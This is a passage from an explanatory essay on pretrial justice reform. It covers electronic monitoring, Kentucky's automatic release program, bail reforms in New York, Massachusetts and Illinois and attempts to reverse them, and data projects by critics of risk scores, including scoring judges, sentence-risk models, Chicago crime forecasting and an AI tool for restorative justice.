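Electronic monitoring is the most restrictive kind of supervision, and usually involves an ankle device that reports where a person is or whether they are at home. A month after the Illinois law took effect, Emmett Sanders of the Prison Policy Initiative warned that monitoring was spreading across 70 counties and could undermine the law. Sanders (2023) argues in *Not an alternative* that the devices are unreliable and don't reduce jail populations.

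The Pretrial Fairness Act did restrict electronic monitoring. According to Chicago Appleseed's *The Impact of the Pretrial Fairness Act on Electronic Monitoring*, courts must meet a higher standard before ordering a monitor and must review the order every 60 days. People on monitors are entitled to time outside for essential errands. Prosecutors also face a higher standard for charging someone with escape. Before the law, courts punished people harshly for a faulty device or a missed curfew, Williams reports. Now the state must prove that the person knew about the rule and broke it on purpose.

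Whether electronic monitoring counts as progress depends on what would have happened without it. Niskanen Center's *A Step in the Right Detection* argues for reliable location tracking as a middle option, stricter than ordinary supervision but cheaper and less destructive than incarceration. This argument is persuasive for people who would otherwise be in prison. MediaJustice's *We Need a New Paradigm to Halt the Unprecedented Growth of Electronic Monitoring* gives the abolitionist reply that monitoring is itself a form of incarceration. Illinois law partly reflects this view by giving people who are later convicted credit toward their sentences for time spent on a monitor.

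Whether electronic monitoring reduces confinement depends on what the judge would have done without it. If a court puts monitors on 100 people and would have jailed 80 of them, it has greatly reduced confinement. If it would have jailed only 10, it has put the other 90 under home restrictions without sparing them jail. Few courts record what the judge would have done instead, so a falling jail count can hide the second case.

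### Automatic release in Kentucky

Between 2013 and 2017, Kentucky's courts phased in a program that released people automatically, without a judge's decision, after arrests for certain nonviolent misdemeanors such as shoplifting or driving without a license. The program still used risk scores. It excluded anyone who scored 8 or more on a scale from 2 to 12, which the state calculated from the PSA. But charges excluded far more people than scores did. About 34 percent of cases had an eligible charge, and 75 percent had a low enough score.

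*No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright 2025) compared eligible and ineligible defendants in 99 counties before and after each county joined the program. The two groups had followed parallel trends before then. Albright found no sign that police had changed whom they arrested or that staff had reclassified cases to avoid the rule. This is somewhat reassuring for reforms that base eligibility on the charge.

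| Eligible defendants | Before the program | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Released with no bail of any kind | 19.8% | +50.5 points |
| Required to pay money bail | 32.9% | −20.6 points |
| Out of jail within a day | 76.6% | +13.7 points |
| Average time in jail | 48.9 hours | about −21 hours |
| Missed a court date | 10.7% | +3.3 points |
| New arrest before trial | 8.4% | +0.7 points (could be chance) |

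Jail time fell by about 43 percent, a large drop for any bail reform. Eligible defendants as a group spent 26 fewer days in jail for each additional missed court date.

The increase in missed dates is a problem for reformers who say that money bail does nothing to bring people back. Albright estimates that 12 percent of the people who would have had to pay bail and would have come to court now missed it. Part of the reason is that people in jail can't miss court, but Albright thinks the fear of losing money had also brought people back. Bail that a defendant owes only after missing court made almost no difference. Text reminders like those in Santa Clara County might prevent some of the missed dates, although neither study combined reminders with automatic release.

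Kentucky's earlier law allows an unusually clean comparison with scores. Under House Bill 463, judges could override the default of release without money, and releases rose slightly but the increase did not last. The automatic program used a similar score and worked much better because it didn't need judges to agree. Activists in Illinois had drawn the same lesson. Grace wrote that they wanted "bright-line rules" because they no longer trusted judges to use their powers sparingly.

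This supports the critics, but by less than the 43 percent suggests. Only about a fifth of Kentucky's cases were eligible, so the fall in money bail across all cases was roughly 4 percentage points. In the Utah trial, showing judges a score raised release without cash bail by about 5 points. Most of the Kentucky defendants had also been spending only short periods in jail, so the time saved over a year amounts to about 26 fewer people in jail on an average day, across 99 counties. Murakawa could reasonably call that tinkering. The rule's advantage is that its effect grew over the first year instead of fading, and a legislature could enlarge it by adding more charges to the list.

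New York went further, ending money bail for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies based on the charge, without a risk score. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) summarizes a study that followed defendants for 50 months. In New York City, people released under the reform had lower rearrest rates than people subject to bail or detention under the old law. Another analysis, described in Davis Vanguard's *New York Bail Reform Did Not Increase Recidivism, Study Finds* (2025), found that one group, people who already had a pending case, was arrested more often in the first months after release, though the difference did not persist over two years.

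A pending case is among the facts that count most in the PSA, so defenders of scores could fairly say that New York left out useful information. But a legislature can use that information without a formula, as Illinois did by writing a separate rule for people already on release.

### The racial gap in Massachusetts

In 2017 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that judges must consider what defendants can afford before setting cash bail, and legislators then expanded on the ruling. According to Harvard Kennedy School, researchers there found nearly the opposite of what people who believe money bail punishes poverty would expect, which is that poor Black and Latino neighborhoods would benefit most. The number of white people in jail fell by 40 percent, while, according to Shang, pretrial detention of Black people fell by 3.1 percent.

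If a jail held 100 white and 100 Black defendants and each group shrank at those rates, 60 white and 97 Black defendants would remain. The jail would be about a fifth smaller, but the Black share would rise from 50 to 62 percent. Bernard Harcourt predicted this pattern for places that release people by risk score, but Massachusetts reached it through a rule about money. New Jersey adopted a score when it nearly ended money bail, and the Black share of its jail population stayed at 54 percent.

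Katy Naples-Mitchell, who co-wrote the Harvard report, says the reforms "did nothing to improve racial disparities" and seem to have made them worse. Her first claim is easier to support than her second. Crime and criminal caseloads were also falling in Massachusetts, and she and her co-authors accept that this may explain part of the drop in detention. If the fall in cases was mainly among white defendants, the racial gap would have widened even without the bail rule.

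Still, the rule's limits help explain why it did so little for Black defendants. It told judges to consider a person's finances but did not forbid bail the person couldn't pay. Courts could also hold people for other reasons, including a finding of dangerousness, an outstanding warrant or an alleged probation violation, so the rule would help least where police and courts relied on those reasons.

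Judges' discretion can widen racial gaps even when a score doesn't. Shang also reports that New York City's newer assessment recommended release without conditions for 88 percent of defendants from 2021 to 2023, with little variation by race. In violent felony cases, judges released 43 percent of white defendants without conditions, compared with 32 percent of Hispanic defendants and 26 percent of Black defendants. Differences in the charges may explain some of this gap, but the assessment doesn't seem to be causing it.

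Illinois shows a similar racial pattern. In the Chicago hearings that volunteers watched, 96 percent of the people prosecutors wanted to jail were Black or Latino. The Chicago Reporter's *Illinois ended cash bail. Who gets held before trial in 2026?* finds that disparities persist, particularly among people charged with gun possession. Those charges depend on whom the police decide to search, so a rule that starts from the charge reflects earlier policing decisions, much as an arrest-based score does. The evidence from Massachusetts and Chicago suggests that a commitment to decarceration, which the Pretrial Justice Institute credits for successful reforms, doesn't reduce racial concentration by itself.

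Williams concedes another drawback of the Illinois law. Some people who could once have bought their release now can't if a judge detains them, though they still have a path to release that doesn't depend on wealth. Williams thinks the group is small and still considers the law abolitionist, because it rules out jail for most charges. Williams compares it to the abolition of slavery, which Pennsylvania and other Northern states began long before the Thirteenth Amendment. The comparison is a reasonable answer to abolitionists who dismiss every partial law, but it assumes that Illinois will keep moving in the same direction.

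### Bringing money bail back

Opponents have tried to reverse these reforms almost from the start. Illinois Republicans and many sheriffs campaigned in 2022 on repealing the state's law, and when that failed, opponents sued. The law survived but took effect more than eight months late. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, studied places that had changed their bail rules and reports that three later reversed the changes wholly or partly, and that detention rose in two others, which reformers had not intended. It says lawmakers often scapegoated bail reform for rising crime, especially during the pandemic.

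In August 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Taking Steps to End Cashless Bail to Protect Americans*, directing the attorney general to list the states and localities that had largely ended money bail for crimes that threaten public safety. He also directed federal agencies to identify grants and contracts that the government could suspend in those places. The threat applies whether or not a place uses a risk score, so New Jersey and Illinois face the same pressure even though they replaced money bail in different ways.

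North Carolina restricted pretrial release after a single killing. In 2025 a man with schizophrenia and a long history of contact with the police fatally stabbed Iryna Zarutska, a Ukrainian refugee. Shang reports that legislators introduced "Iryna's Law" within a month, and it passed quickly. The law ends release on recognizance, in which a defendant promises to return to court, and expands the list of charges for which judges must presume against release. It pays for a study of mental health and the criminal courts but doesn't directly fund treatment. Kentucky had more than tripled its use of release on recognizance for low-level arrests, with no clear increase in new arrests.

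## What data work do the critics support?

Many critics of risk scores use data themselves. The Brooklyn Community Bail Fund counted its clients' court appearances to challenge New York City's tool, and volunteers in Chicago recorded what judges did at detention hearings. Green tells data scientists that the change he wants "does not require us to abandon our technical expertise." He asks them to work out what a just system would look like before they choose a method, and to accept that the best reform may not involve an algorithm.

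### Green's order of questions

In his 2022 article on fairness, Green turns this advice into a procedure in which reformers examine the inequality first and the algorithm last. They ask whether differences in the data reflect a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If both answers are no, Green accepts the usual mathematical tests of fairness. For pretrial detention he answers yes to both, because oppression helps explain the racial gap in rearrest, and detention takes away the freedom of defendants with high risk scores and hurts their chances of finding work.

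Next, reformers choose what to change. Some reforms would shrink the racial gap in risk before anyone reaches court. Green cites research showing that better access to education, welfare and affordable housing reduces crime, and he would also decriminalize some behavior. Others would reduce the harm of being judged risky. A county could stop detaining people for misdemeanors, or respond to a high score with help.

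Reformers ask only then whether an algorithm would be useful. Green's examples include a San Francisco project to keep mothers and babies in a nutrition program, and statistical studies that supported the campaign against stop-and-frisk. Several states also use algorithms to expunge criminal records faster. The legislature decides which records qualify, and the software finds them without making predictions about people. Green thinks this is likely to help poor and minority residents most, though that depends on which convictions the legislature includes.

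Green admits that his questions have no neutral answers. Supporters of risk scores tend not to see the hierarchies he sees, so he wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant say. He accepts that many good reforms can't pass soon, and describes all the alternatives he has in mind as "in some form, incremental." He is therefore closer to the gradualists than his criticism of them suggests. His procedure gives little guidance to a county that could free some people now by adopting a score but has no prospect of limiting detention by law.

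### Causes instead of predictions

Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018), in *Interventions over Predictions*, want to change what the statistics are used for. In their account, the earliest assessments, in the 1920s, relied on clinicians' judgment and were meant to guide treatment. By the 1970s many officials had stopped believing that treatment worked, and they turned to formulas based on fixed factors such as age and criminal history. From the 1980s designers added factors that can change, such as employment and drug use, so that staff could decide what help to offer. But they kept using regression, which can find factors associated with rearrest without showing what causes it.

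Suppose unemployed defendants are rearrested more often than others. A prediction tool can become more accurate by adding points for unemployment, but someone designing a program needs to know whether a job would lower the chance of rearrest, or whether something else, such as addiction, causes both the unemployment and the arrests. Barabas and colleagues would use machine learning to pick out promising factors from a large set, then test them with causal inference, a family of methods for estimating what happens when something changes. They would study bail, which is already an intervention, in the same way. One study they cite found that high bail amounts increased reoffending in the long run.

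The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which does statistical work, makes a similar complaint about missed hearings in *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness* (2023). It quotes a public defender on the tools: "They don't ask why someone might miss court—they just tally risk factors." The reason can matter a lot. *Flipping the Script on Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (Meyer, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) cites an audit of a Colorado tool that put anyone who had missed a hearing in the past year in a high-risk category. The court itself had treated 28 percent of missed hearings as having little or no consequence.

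Text reminders in Santa Clara County, which reduced jailing over missed court dates, show what a search for interventions can achieve. The Bail Project's *Are Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Setting the Stage for AI Judges?* recommends reminders along with stable jobs, housing, childcare and mental health care. The group says its clients return for more than 90 percent of their court dates without putting up any of their own money. That figure has no comparison group, so some clients may have returned without the group's help.

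Finding a cause that a program can change is much harder than finding a predictor. The subsidized-job trials in Megan Stevenson's review tested roughly the idea in the unemployment example and showed no significant effect on recidivism.

A legislature could also write a diagnostic tool into parole law, as Louisiana's did with TIGER. The tool would probably hold more sensitive information than TIGER does, such as a prisoner's addictions or lack of housing.

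### Scoring the officials

Movva (2021) argues in *Fairness Deconstructed* that data scientists should stop scoring individuals and study how police and courts criminalize whole communities. In *Studying Up*, Barabas, Doyle and colleagues (2020) borrow a related idea from anthropology, "studying up", which means researching people who hold power. They apply it to bail by directing questions about risk at the people who run the courts.

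Agwunobi, Barabas and colleagues, in *Judicial Risk Assessment*, describe a "speculative project" that gives judges a risk score for how likely they are to jail someone unlawfully before trial. *The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process* explains how they built it. They used court records from one jurisdiction, where a judge must set bail within 24 hours of arrest and review it if the person is still in jail 24 hours later. If someone stayed in jail for more than 48 hours on bail they couldn't afford, the researchers recorded a "Failure to Adhere" to the Constitution, a play on "failure to appear."

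Courts collect personal facts about defendants but not about judges, so the researchers searched the web for the judges' ages, marital status and education. They wanted to see whether such facts would predict judges' behavior as well as they predict defendants'. Given one decision that led to a long detention and one that didn't, their best model scored the first higher 79 percent of the time. They cite an equivalent figure of 66.4 percent for the Public Safety Assessment.

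That comparison doesn't show that judges are more predictable than defendants, because the two models predict different events from different data. Long detention is also an imperfect sign that a judge broke the law, since some judges may have reviewed bail properly and left it unchanged. Critics make the same objection to using arrest as a measure of crime. The project works better as an argument about fairness, because a judge who resents being scored on marital status has much the same complaint as a defendant whom COMPAS scores partly on their neighborhood.

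Meyer and colleagues built a tool that a defense lawyer might use to estimate a federal defendant's risk of an unusually long sentence. Using 57,080 sentences from 2016 and 2017, they first modeled how long a sentence would normally be, given the charge, the criminal record and the guideline calculation. If the model predicts 40 months for a particular set of facts, with a standard deviation of 10 months, the cutoff for the longest tenth of sentences is about 53 months (40 + 1.28 × 10). The model would therefore flag a sentence of 54 months. In practice, it flagged about 6 percent of all sentences.

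A second model predicted which defendants would get a flagged sentence, using only facts that shouldn't matter in law. These included the defendant's race, education and citizenship, the place and month of sentencing, and the party of the president who appointed the judge. Defendants in the top fifth of predicted risk were about four times as likely to get a flagged sentence as those in the bottom fifth. The model was about as accurate as many risk tools that courts use.

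Even in the top group, only about 12 percent of defendants received a flagged sentence, so most of the warnings would be wrong. But a wrong warning leads a defense lawyer to do some extra preparation, while a wrong label in a bail hearing can keep someone in jail for weeks. Meyer and colleagues also suggest that lawyers could use the scores in requests for early release, and judges could use them to decide which cases need a closer look.

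Their main problem is deciding which sentences are too long. The model compares each sentence with similar ones, so it treats typical federal punishment as reasonable, a view Naomi Murakawa rejects. The "legally relevant" facts it uses may also be biased. Meyer and colleagues cite research showing that after a change in the sentencing rules, more drug cases involved amounts just above the threshold for harsher treatment, particularly when the defendant was Black or Hispanic. The model would treat those defendants' crimes as more serious.

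### One finding, several readings

Ziosi and Pruss (2024), in *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, studied how people use evidence of bias. They examined an algorithm that University of Chicago researchers published in 2022 to forecast where crime will occur in Chicago. No police department was using it at the time of the study. Its developers had also used it to look for bias in policing. When crime rose in wealthier neighborhoods, arrests rose there too, but arrests in poorer neighborhoods fell without a matching fall in crime. The developers blamed limited police resources and proposed moving patrols to where the need was greatest.

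Ziosi interviewed 18 people, mostly from the Chicago area, for an average of 39 minutes. Seven worked for community organizations, six were researchers and five worked in or with the public sector, including two police officers. She and Pruss coded the transcripts for recurring themes. Three of the researchers saw a problem in how police allocate patrols. One said that some neighborhoods are "both over- and under-policed at the same time." A county commissioner spoke of implicit bias and training. One of the officers denied any over-policing: "We're there because the data says that's where we need to be."

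People from community organizations more often saw the result of segregation and decades of disinvestment. Several wanted to abandon such tools and spend the money on the neighborhoods. The word "overpoliced" also had two meanings. The developers' paper implied that wealthier areas got more policing because they had more resources, but most of the people Ziosi interviewed used the word for poorer areas.

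The Chicago data can't settle this disagreement. Fewer arrests per crime could mean that police neglect victims in poor neighborhoods. Police could also be stopping too many innocent people there, but the algorithm's data cover reported crimes and arrests, not stops.

Ziosi and Pruss favor the community organizations' reading. They argue that people who have lived with policing and prison can see injustices that officials and academics miss. But one community worker told them that many older Black residents ask for more police because police are "the only tool they know." James Forman Jr.'s history of Washington, DC, gives that explanation some support, since Black leaders there asked for jobs and schools as well as police. Still, if experience gives people special insight, the residents who want more police have it too. The study's sample is also small, only eight of the people interviewed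 knew the algorithm directly, and Ziosi and Pruss say they oppose tools of this kind.

### *AI for Abolition?*

Some abolitionists want technology of their own. For *AI for Abolition?*, Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine practitioners of restorative and transformative justice from around the United States. Restorative justice brings together those who caused harm and those who suffered it to repair the damage, and transformative justice also tries to change the conditions behind the harm. Six of the practitioners then joined a "dreaming session," where small groups imagined mediating a conflict and discussed how technology could help.

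The practitioners wanted a language model to prepare agendas, draft emails, transcribe sessions, give them feedback and help them unwind afterward. None of these jobs would have the model deal directly with the people in conflict. They resemble the paperwork that Alex Chohlas-Wood wants software to do for city officials, except that the practitioners work outside the courts.

Practitioners also wanted numbers for funders, who ask questions such as "How have you decreased recidivism?" Erin Collins criticizes the use of recidivism as a measure because it accepts the justice system's own goals. Even people building alternatives to prison may have to report it to keep operating.

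Wang and colleagues turned what they heard into a test for language models. People will compare two answers to the same request, pick the better one, and rate each on 12 values. An answer does well if it avoids words such as "punishment," asks about differences in power between the people involved, and recognizes when going to the police or the courts would do more harm. The researchers had not yet run the test when they published the paper. It would show whether a model's answers reflect practitioners' values, but it would take a different study to measure whether the model helps repair harm or keeps anyone out of jail. Recording the sessions is also risky, because a prosecutor might want a transcript in which someone admits to hurting another person, unless the law protects it.

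### Would better data change anything?

Some critics expect courts and police to fit better data into their existing practices as easily as they did risk scores. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four criminal courts, finds that judges cite scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. Judges could use a diagnosis of a defendant's needs the same way. In Chicago, one officer who spoke to Ziosi thought the crime algorithm could help the police market themselves as transparent and accountable. One of its developers didn't want police to use it directly to assign patrols, but the code is open, so the developers can't control who uses it.

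Reformers can fairly ask whether any of these projects has changed an outcome. Green insists that risk scores be judged by their effects on people's lives, so his alternatives should be too. Most have little evidence of such effects so far. The score for judges was a demonstration, and Meyer and colleagues tested how well their model predicts sentences, but not whether using it shortens them.

The best examples of data changing policy come from investigations of particular police practices. Statistics helped the plaintiffs win the 2013 case against stop-and-frisk in New York. In 2019, Chicago's police department ended its "heat list" of people it thought likely to commit or suffer violence, after investigations found the list inaccurate, ineffective and racially biased. City officials later announced that they would also drop ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire and sends officers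 to the scene, after investigations linked it to more unconstitutional stops. Data were only part of the reason, because opposition to ShotSpotter had also grown after police killed 13-year-old Adam Toledo in a 2021 incident involving the system.

The strongest evidence that a data project kept people out of jail is still the randomized trial of text reminders. Critics who want to study officials face an obstacle the reminder researchers didn't, because they need records from the institutions they are investigating. The judge project began as an ordinary study of bail decisions, but the state decided that using its data to study judges was too politically risky.
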